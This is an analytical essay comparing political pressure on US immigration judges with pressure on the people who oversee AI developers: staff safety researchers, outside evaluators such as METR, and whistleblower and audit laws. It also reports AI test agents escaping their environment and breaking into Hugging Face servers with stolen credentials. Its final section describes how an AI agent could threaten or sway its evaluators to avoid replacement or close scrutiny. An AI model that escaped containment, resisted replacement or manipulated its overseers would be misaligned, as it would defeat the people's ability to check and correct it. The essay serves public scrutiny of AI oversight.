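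### Who left the courts

In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a nonprofit that compiles government records. The departures equal 38 percent of the 735 judges serving in September 2024. Under President Biden, about 5 percent left each year. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 were serving before Trump returned to office.

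Many of the judges who left were not fired. Mathur and Bustillo (2026), in *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges*, counted 202 departures in the year to February 2026, nearly 100 of them firings. Ana Partida, who retired from a San Diego court, told them she had wanted to stay much longer but no longer felt free to decide cases under the law as she interpreted it.

The Trump administration mainly fired judges who often ruled against the government. Nehamas, McCann and colleagues (2026) found in a New York Times investigation that the fired judges had granted asylum to 46 percent of applicants during Trump's second term. Judges who kept their jobs granted it to 15 percent, and new appointees to about 6 percent. Almost all the fired judges had been appointed by Democratic administrations, and more than half had once represented immigrants.

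Probation, rather than retaliation, explains some of this pattern. The Trump administration often dismissed judges near the end of their two-year probation, and the Biden administration had hired nearly everyone who was on probation in 2025. But 12 of the 70 dismissed judges covered in Michigan Public's *The DOJ has been firing judges with immigrant defense backgrounds* had started before 2023 and had already finished probation.

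Location also explains part of the gap between 46 and 15 percent. The administration fired more than half of the 21 judges in San Francisco, for example, where grant rates had been high. But the pattern also appears within a single city. *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (Schuettler, 2025) found that the New York judges fired on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum or other relief in 85.5 percent of cases on average, more than 20 points above the city's average before Trump took office.

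### Dividing up the fall in asylum grants

The three rates from Nehamas and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the effect of changes in who the judges are from the effect of changes in how they decide. The illustration below assumes that every judge hears the same number of cases, that the fired judges made up 13 percent of the original group, and that new judges make up 57 percent of the current one. The starting rate is uncertain. TRAC's national figure for the end of Biden's presidency was 32 percent, while the average across his term was about 42 percent.

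| Step | Average grant rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Under Biden | 32% to 42% | |
| Same judges, at their rates under Trump | 19% | −13 to −23 |
| Fired judges gone | 15% | −4 |
| New judges fill 57% of posts | 10% | −5 |

Removal and replacement together account for 9 points. The other 13 to 23 points come from lower grant rates among judges who were already serving, whether because of fear, different cases or new law.

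This result depends heavily on the judges who resigned, because the table treats them as if they ruled like those who stayed. If they would have granted asylum as often as the fired judges, the average with everyone still in post would have been 27 percent instead of 19. Departures and replacements would then account for 17 points, which is more than half of the fall from either starting rate. They would account for exactly half if the resigned judges would have granted asylum in about 23 percent of cases (for a starting rate of 32 percent) or 43 percent (for a starting rate of 42 percent). Most of the change therefore probably happened among existing judges, but this is not certain.

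Other simplifications overstate the effect of replacement. TRAC classed 217 judges as too recently appointed to have decided enough asylum cases for its individual reports, so new judges must have heard much less than 57 percent of the year's cases. If they heard 30 percent, the final average would be about 12 percent and replacement would account for less than 3 points. Timing also explains part of the gap between fired and retained judges. Many of the fired judges left in 2025, when overall grant rates were higher, while the 15 percent rate for retained judges includes later months, when rates were lower.

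By June 2026 the national asylum grant rate was 5.5 percent, below the 10 percent in the illustration. Even if the new judges had granted no asylum and the longer-serving judges had heard only 43 percent of cases, the longer-serving judges could have averaged no more than 13 percent that month.

### The same judges, deciding differently

TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. New personnel can't explain this increase, because TRAC compared the same judges in both years.

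However, these 130 judges are the ones who kept their jobs. If the administration tended to dismiss judges who continued to grant asylum, the remaining judges will include an unusually large share who began denying it more often. The comparison also starts four years before the firings, so some of the increase in denials came under Biden.

The national grant rate had already fallen from over 50 percent to 32 percent before Trump took office. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reported a drop from 38.2 percent in August 2024 to 19.2 percent a year later, with no visible break when the administration changed. If the rate had kept falling at the pace of Biden's last five months, it would have reached about 11 percent by June 2026 without any dismissals. A trend seldom keeps a constant pace for that long, and TRAC later reported that the decline had generally accelerated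 under Trump. But because the decline began before the dismissals, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate their effect.

### Different cases and different counting

Andrew Arthur, a former immigration judge who now writes for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, attributes the decline in the grant rate to Biden's policies. In *White House Declares the ‘Era of Amnesty’ in the Immigration Courts* (2026), he argues that the Biden administration released millions of people at the border with little screening, so many weak claims later reached the courts. He adds that the administration dismissed or shelved nearly a million cases, which kept many likely denials out of the statistics and made the earlier grant rate look higher.

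Nehamas and colleagues tested part of this explanation by adjusting for applicants' nationality, date of entry and whether they were in detention, and the broad decline persisted. Judges also ruled more harshly on people who had arrived before Biden's presidency. The adjustment makes it unlikely that a change in applicants explains the whole decline, but court records don't show how strong each person's evidence was.

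Arthur also points out that the grant rate depends on how analysts count abandoned claims, typically those of people who stop coming to court. In the last three months of 2025, judges granted 3,250 claims, denied 21,309 and declared 22,106 abandoned. Between fiscal 2024 and those three months, the grant rate fell by more than two thirds on either count, from 45.7 to 13 percent without the abandoned claims and from 36.2 to 7 percent with them.

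Abandonment isn't entirely the applicant's doing, though. Judge Matthew Beese, whom the administration appointed in Chicago, had granted 13 claims, denied 212 and ruled 511 abandoned, according to *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court* (Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen). A judge can rule a claim abandoned because the applicant missed a hearing or because fingerprints or documents were missing. Court managers also have some influence through scheduling. A sitting judge told NOTUS that judges have little control over their schedules. NOTUS also reported that the agency has scheduled as many as 150 cases before one judge in a single morning, often with little notice to the applicants. If applicants don't appear, the judge must order them deported.

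### New law without new judges

Eva Saltzman, a Chicago judge whom the administration fired in July 2026, told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that she had been deciding cases "very differently" from two or three years earlier. The Board of Immigration Appeals, whose published rulings bind immigration judges, had narrowed the grounds for asylum, so people who would once have qualified no longer did. Saltzman had little reason to flatter the administration, and her account describes a judge following the law rather than giving in to a threat, though data on case outcomes would look the same either way.

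Trump's first term provides a cleaner test. In June 2018 the attorney general ruled that victims of gang or domestic violence would generally not qualify for asylum. *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication* (Hausman, Ho and colleagues, 2022) found that grants then fell suddenly for Central Americans, who often made such claims, but not for Chinese applicants, who rarely did. The drop was concentrated among the judges who had granted asylum most often, and was similar for Obama's and Trump's appointees. A large drop among such judges is therefore not proof of fear, because they have the most decisions to change when the rules tighten.

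New judges made no measurable difference in that period. Trump's first-term appointees ordered more deportations on average, but the gap disappeared when Hausman and colleagues compared judges in the same court at the same time. This supports an earlier result from Kim and Semet's *An Empirical Study of Political Control over Immigration Adjudication* (2020), which used more than 830,000 cases. Hausman and colleagues think that career officials' role in choosing candidates kept the administration from selecting allies. After the same adjustment, even the judges George W. Bush's administration chose through an openly political process ordered deportation only 0.5 percentage points more often than its other appointees.

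The 6 percent rate for the newest judges needs a similar comparison, since they may have been sent disproportionately to strict courts or to detention centres. A partial comparison is possible in Chicago, where judges hired since 2025 had granted 25 of 1,638 claims in 2026, or 1.5 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for the whole court. Recruitment has also changed since the first term. The Justice Department now advertises for "deportation judges", and many of its new appointees are former immigration prosecutors or military lawyers.

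### What judges say about the pressure

More than two dozen judges who had served in Trump's second term told Nehamas and colleagues that they felt consistent pressure to order deportations or risk their jobs. "All of us are looking over our shoulders," said Holly D'Andrea, who heads the judges' union and was appointed by the first Trump administration. Anam Petit, a judge fired in Virginia, described "a climate of fear" among the judges who remained, according to Government Executive (2025).

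The judges had specific reasons to worry. In June 2025 Sirce Owen, then acting head of the agency that runs the immigration courts, sent a memo accusing some judges of tolerating bias in favour of immigrants and warning that judges who favoured one side could face discipline. Two federal employees said White House and Justice Department officials monitored how often each judge granted asylum. A sitting judge said judges had to tell a supervisor every time they released someone on bond.

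Christopher Day, a military lawyer serving as a temporary judge, wrote to Congress that the agency's next director, Daren Margolin, had told new judges during their training that they had autonomy. According to Day, Margolin also told them that the agency had fired almost 100 judges and was watching new ones very carefully. Day then granted asylum far more often than any other temporary judge and lost the post within two months. The department never explained the dismissal, but the other temporary judges could easily conclude that Day was fired for granting asylum so often.

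This testimony makes a chilling effect likely but doesn't show how large it is. Evidence from the first term suggests that pressure can change rulings even without mass dismissals. In October 2018 the department began evaluating immigration judges partly by how many cases they completed. An analysis in ProMarket compared the same judges' rulings before and after the change. Judges who had previously ruled more often for immigrants showed the largest increase in deportation orders against absent applicants, which close cases quickly. In some groups the increase was as much as 10 percentage points. Because the policy rewarded speed without changing who qualified for asylum, this comparison separates the effect of pressure from the effect of legal changes better than the 2025 and 2026 figures do.

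Immigration judges worried about their superiors' reactions even before the removals. In *Who Controls the Immigration Bureaucracy?*, Stobb, Miller and Kennedy examined over 900,000 decisions and argued that immigration judges look mostly to the federal courts because they fear having their rulings overturned. That fear can make a judge more accurate if the higher court is independent, but a judge who fears dismissal has a reason to please the government, which is a party to the case.

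### Bias or independence

The Justice Department says it is correcting bias. A spokesperson told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the department does not target judges for their earlier careers and evaluates all of them on impartiality, productivity and adherence to the law. Another told Nehamas and colleagues that many people who entered under Biden had "no legitimate claims of government persecution", and that Owen's memo did not tell judges to rule for either side. EOIR, the agency that runs the courts and is again led by Owen, also points to faster work. It reported nearly 974,000 completed cases in fiscal 2026, the most in its history, and more than 300 new permanent judges (EOIR, 2026).

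Differences between judges give this argument some support. According to TRAC, one San Francisco judge had granted asylum in 97.1 percent of cases and another in 4.8 percent. Unless their cases were extremely different, at least one of them was often wrong.

But raw gaps like this one can mislead, because judges in the same court may serve in different years or hear different kinds of applicants. In *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, Auerbach and Sobel (2026) compared judges only with colleagues who could have received the same case, using applications filed between 2007 and 2014. Large differences remained for a few of New York's busiest judges, but in Los Angeles the average gaps between busy judges and their peers were under 10 points. Across the 16 largest courts, they estimate that two judges eligible for the same case would have decided it the same way about 78 percent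 of the time. For this estimate, they assumed that unrecorded evidence, such as an applicant's testimony, mattered as much as the facts on file.

The department overwhelmingly dismissed judges who granted asylum more often than their peers, and mostly kept those who denied nearly every claim. This fits an attempt to lower the grant rate better than an attempt to reduce inconsistency, which would look for outliers in both directions. It doesn't prove that the old rate was right. A court can be too generous on average, and no independent body has re-examined a sample of the claims to check whether this one was.

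Earlier administrations dismissed judges too, on a much smaller scale. In 2022 Biden's Justice Department dismissed at least six judges Trump had appointed, and Republicans accused it of political interference. In 2025 Trump's Justice Department reinstated two of them, saying it could not be confident that the dismissals had been lawful.

### Little protection against dismissal

During Trump's first term, immigration judges could generally expect to keep their jobs unless the department showed cause. In 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, ruled that the attorney general can remove them at will, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The judges who lost planned to take the case to a federal appeals court. In *Trump effectively ended asylum*, Romo (2026) reported in November that the Supreme Court would soon consider whether some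 of the wider changes to asylum deny people due process.

Federal rules still require immigration judges to exercise independent judgment. Arthur argues that this independence was always limited, because Congress made the judges subject to whatever supervision the attorney general prescribes. But Dana Leigh Marks, a former immigration judge, objects to this arrangement, saying that "the boss of the prosecutor should not be the boss of the judge". Moving the courts out of the executive branch would make it harder for a president to dismiss judges over their rulings. It would not stop Congress or the appeals courts from narrowing asylum law, so grant rates could stay low even if judges no longer feared dismissal.

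## The people and organisations that oversee AI developers

Safety researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes Claude, work for the companies whose models they test. Much of the checking of advanced AI has this flaw, which Marks also saw in the immigration courts. The researchers look for dangerous abilities, study how models misbehave, write safety reports and sometimes argue for delay. They also tend to learn of problems before outsiders do.

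An AI developer can dismiss the employees who oversee it. It usually also pays them partly in shares, so they may lose money if they give a warning that delays a product. OpenAI's terms once also allowed the company to cancel shares that employees had already earned. According to CapEdge, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that OpenAI had removed those provisions, along with clauses that stopped employees from disparaging the company. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, made the cancellation of shares a key issue in a letter to Altman.

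Outside evaluators include nonprofits such as METR, which tests what advanced models can do and how risky they are. These evaluators may fear losing access more than losing a fee, because the public version of a model reveals little about how the company trains, monitors and uses its models internally. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

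Government investigators depend less on a company's goodwill, because they can demand documents. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in autumn 2026, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But government investigators answer to politicians or voters. A June 2026 Supreme Court decision about an FTC member lets the president dismiss the commissioners in charge of that investigation.

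People who campaign for oversight can face pressure too. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, of a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law, accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). OpenAI had served Calvin with a subpoena during its legal fight with Elon Musk, and said it wanted to understand why the nonprofit had supported Musk's side.

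### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

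OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

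The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
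| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked for the access to be removed, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| Balesni | No individual reason made public | Senior colleagues supported his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

They also denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about methods that might make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their work because they were trying to get companies to agree on limits to such methods. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

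According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones. The company found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

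### Misconduct, retaliation or both

The two sides agree on many of the facts, including that Wang opened a sensitive email, that Korbak communicated closely with METR, and that Balesni shared documents. They disagree about whether the researchers had permission and whether they gave away secrets.

Both someone leaking secrets and someone discussing security flaws who worried about hackers would want disappearing messages. The messages might have shown who was right, but they may no longer exist. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company could have good reason to protect that, whatever the researchers' motives.

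Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, while the company has not connected the dismissals with METR in its public statements. Without a written reason, outsiders can't tell which account is accurate. Wang's case is different because the email had no obvious connection with METR. OpenAI may have found a separate violation during a thorough investigation, or it may have been looking for a reason to dismiss Wang.

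The best test would be how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar information with outsiders for other purposes, such as closing a sale. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions asking, among other things, what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November but, as members of the minority party, could not compel a reply.

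Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers no longer worked at OpenAI and had an interest in saying this, so it is weak evidence. But dismissals without a clear explanation can frighten staff even if the company acted fairly. Staff who know why a colleague was dismissed can avoid doing the same thing, but if they know only that two colleagues lost their jobs after working with METR, they may avoid METR. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would reduce this fear without requiring the company to tolerate leaks.

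They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it named METR as one of four outside assessors. But METR's new contacts may tell it less than Korbak did.

Staff can also learn to keep quiet without anyone being punished. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Staff who expect that reply have less reason to report later problems.

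### Leaving and staying

Other overseers resigned. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, but judged current models to be low-risk. Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment of its models the same month.

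David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within a few months, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported another group of public resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic. That month, *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (Demand Progress, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who warned about an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Demand Progress, a campaign group that favours stricter laws, did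 not give OpenAI's reasons. A company can also weaken oversight by reorganising it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

However, the 2024 departures did not leave OpenAI with only compliant staff. Wang returned in 2025 after leading a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Balesni, who joined from outside, had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Replacements can be as strict as the people who left, as long as strict people still want the job, but the dismissals may make such people harder to recruit.

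On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign. There is a reasonable case for this, since safety researchers lend a company their skills and reputation, and they can usually speak more freely after they leave.

The main objection to resigning is that it leaves people who are less worried in charge. Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 safety staff would object to a dangerous release. If 30 of those 40 resign and the company doesn't replace them, the share who would object falls from 40 percent to 14 percent.

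Objectors give up little influence by leaving if executives would have overruled them anyway, but much more if one respected person among them could have delayed the release. A company might change its policy to keep 30 people who threatened to resign together, but if the same people leave one at a time over two years, it can adjust to each departure. Hubinger's estimate also shows that some of those who stay are very worried.

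No study has yet measured whether the remaining staff at either company became less strict. Published safety reports can't easily show this, because each covers a different model and outsiders don't know which problems the staff saw but left out. A researcher could ask the same employees to judge similar test cases before and after a colleague's dismissal, or count how often they raised concerns internally. Outside evaluators with access to internal records might be able to count those concerns if the company agreed.

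### How a developer can penalise an evaluator

A developer can't fire the staff of an outside evaluator such as METR, but it can give its next model to a different evaluator. It can also shorten an evaluator's visit, exclude a system that might produce embarrassing results, redact evidence or let an agreement lapse. All of these can have innocent explanations, such as a security concern or a lack of time, so they are even harder to identify as retaliation than a dismissal is.

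The Hugging Face investigation shows how much control a developer can have over an outside investigation. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, claims that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data from only one week of the incident. Outside researchers later found nearly 20,000 more posts, which suggest, according to the letter, that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Representative Casar's office also objected to the investigation's limited scope and to OpenAI's failure to release its logs.

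OpenAI set these limits before METR had reported anything, so they were not retaliation. They could still keep an evaluator from finding something the company would dislike. A developer could also impose such limits after an unwelcome report and give the same reasons.

METR's experience at Anthropic is more encouraging. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Anthropic then gave METR more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, compared with three in March. But a company usually wants to know about flaws in its own security,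 so a finding that its models are too dangerous to release would be a harder test of its tolerance for unwelcome results.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Anthropic announced such an arrangement for six METR employees in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

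| | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's power over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms look stronger for METR, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI spreads the work among four organisations, which makes it harder for the company to silence all of them. This also lets OpenAI compare them, and the announced terms don't stop it from favouring the most lenient when the agreements come up for renewal. A request to delay publication could matter a great deal if OpenAI were about to release the model in question.

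One of METR's first reports under Anthropic's terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

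The redactions may have been entirely justified, but they leave readers to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This protection is valuable because a company that removes damaging evidence can't conceal that something important is missing.

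METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. So METR didn't simply repeat Anthropic's view, even though it depended on the company for access. The disagreement was fairly mild, though, and how Anthropic treats METR in 2027 will be better evidence than how it behaved while the arrangement was new.

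Critics think these arrangements are too weak to count as oversight. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

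Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The working arrangements are similar, but bank examiners work for a government agency and the bank can't end their inspection, whereas Anthropic can end METR's.

### Conflicts of interest, payment and rotation

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also supplied equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Refusing fees prevents a developer from threatening to withhold them, but it doesn't protect an evaluator whose reputation and donations depend on continued access to the best models. Not every evaluator can work for free.

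Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Such periods would make it harder for a company to reward a friendly evaluator with a job. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A central fund like Gujarat's would be one such method.

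They also want a body modelled on the PCAOB that could discipline auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. Evaluators would then have a reason to fear being too lenient, as American company auditors do. Many of the 45 or so contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows. But several of the proposals would restrict those same organisations, so simple self-interest doesn't explain them well.

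Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer and evaluator agree on access, independence and legal protection before the work starts, so that the developer can't bargain over them once it knows what the evaluator has found. Evaluators would see whatever employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing anything else. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, stating whether any redactions were material to its conclusions. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to the government if that failed.

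These rules would make several forms of retaliation easier to see. For instance, a developer that refused access to logs after a critical report would have to explain why, and the overseer could mention the refusal in its next report. But the developer could still decline to renew the agreement. A guaranteed minimum term would help with that, as it would for company auditors.

Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to be continuous, because the systems change quickly. Continuity helps evaluators understand a company, but gives them more time to become friends with its staff and more to lose by upsetting them. Mandatory rotation would limit both problems, though knowledge of the company would be lost, as it is when company auditors rotate. Rotating only individual evaluators would still leave their organisation dependent on the developer for access.

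### Too few evaluators

All these proposals require more qualified evaluators than currently exist. METR is part of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements, and its autumn assessment of Anthropic used fewer than three full-time people. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to increase the number of auditors quickly without losing quality.

Suppose six organisations can carry out embedded assessments and three developers each want two of them at a time, so all six are busy. If every developer had to change evaluators every two years, the same three pairs would rotate among the developers, and each pair would return to its first developer after four years away. An evaluator would therefore have reason to stay on good terms with a company after leaving it, as audit partners in China do when they expect to return to a client.

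With only three developers, an evaluator that lost access to one would also lose a third of the market. An audit office with many clients risks less by offending one. But a developer that drops a strict evaluator has few others to choose from, and outsiders will probably notice. Because developers and evaluators are both scarce, each has some power over the other, though an established evaluator such as METR will have much more than a new one.

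Cooling-off periods would further reduce the supply of evaluators. Balesni moved from an evaluator to a developer, and Wang moved from a developer to a government institute and back. A ban on such moves would remove the suspicion that evaluators are trying to impress future employers, but it would also deter some of the people who understand these systems best. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. These would help organisations combine their skills but would not increase the number of evaluators. Training more evaluators takes time, and companies that can offer shares will continue to hire many of them away.

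### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

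If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees in cases like the one at OpenAI, where the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

But the law may not help the three researchers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said California law protects disclosures made to the government or within the company, but not those made to private third parties or the press. He added that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, but reserved judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers. They might have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI had punished them for concerns they raised internally.

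This limit is justified, because without it an employee could hand trade secrets to almost anyone who claimed to work on safety. But it fits poorly with embedded assessments, which rely on employees speaking frankly to outsiders. A narrower rule could protect what employees tell evaluators whom the company has admitted and who have agreed to confidentiality. Employees would still be safer saying nothing unless the rule also protected honest mistakes about what an evaluator is entitled to see.

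The evaluators are not the developer's employees, so SB 53's employment protections don't cover them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice. These could protect an evaluator from a lawsuit, but they wouldn't oblige a developer to invite the evaluator back.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A duty to report incidents makes the public less dependent on whistleblowers, but a company's staff must still recognise an incident and tell their superiors. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial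 and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body. Illinois has a similar general law.

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. Those rules cover reports made inside the company or to the authorities, and public disclosures in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. They would usually not cover private messages to an outside research group. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from their models.

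All these laws are too new for anyone to know how well they work at AI companies.

### Who hires the auditor

Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the law, SB 315, developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The developer therefore chooses the auditor and, as "retain" normally implies, pays it.

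Like a company auditor, an AI developer's auditor that writes a critical report in 2028 could lose the work in 2029 and put off other clients. These auditors may also have a narrower scope than METR has at Anthropic, because their task is to check compliance with the law, and a developer can comply with its published framework even if the framework is weak.

The European code has a similar weakness. Developers that sign it must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, which leaves the developers to arrange the testing. Independence requirements can exclude an evaluator that owns shares in the developer, but they don't necessarily protect an evaluator that wants the developer to hire it again.

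Illinois could still have developers pay for their audits but remove most of their choice of auditor, by adopting a scheme like Gujarat's and assigning accredited auditors for several years at a time. Because there are so few qualified auditors, a developer would probably know most of those on the list, but it would no longer decide which of them to rehire.

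## AI systems that can influence their own evaluators

A developer can put pressure on the people who test its AI models, and in some circumstances the models can too. An AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, may be able to send email, publish web pages and edit files. It could use these abilities to put pressure on an evaluator.

An AI system can influence its evaluators in three ways. It can act against a particular evaluator, for example by threatening someone who plans to replace it. It can shape evaluators' judgement, for example by presenting its work in a way that discourages close reading. It can also affect which people or models evaluate it, and whose approval the developer uses to train the next version. The second and third don't require hostility, and ordinary training could produce either without anyone intending it.

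### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is free software for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month, but volunteers maintain it. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, reviews changes that outsiders propose. Because AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions, the project required a person who understood the change to take responsibility for any new code.

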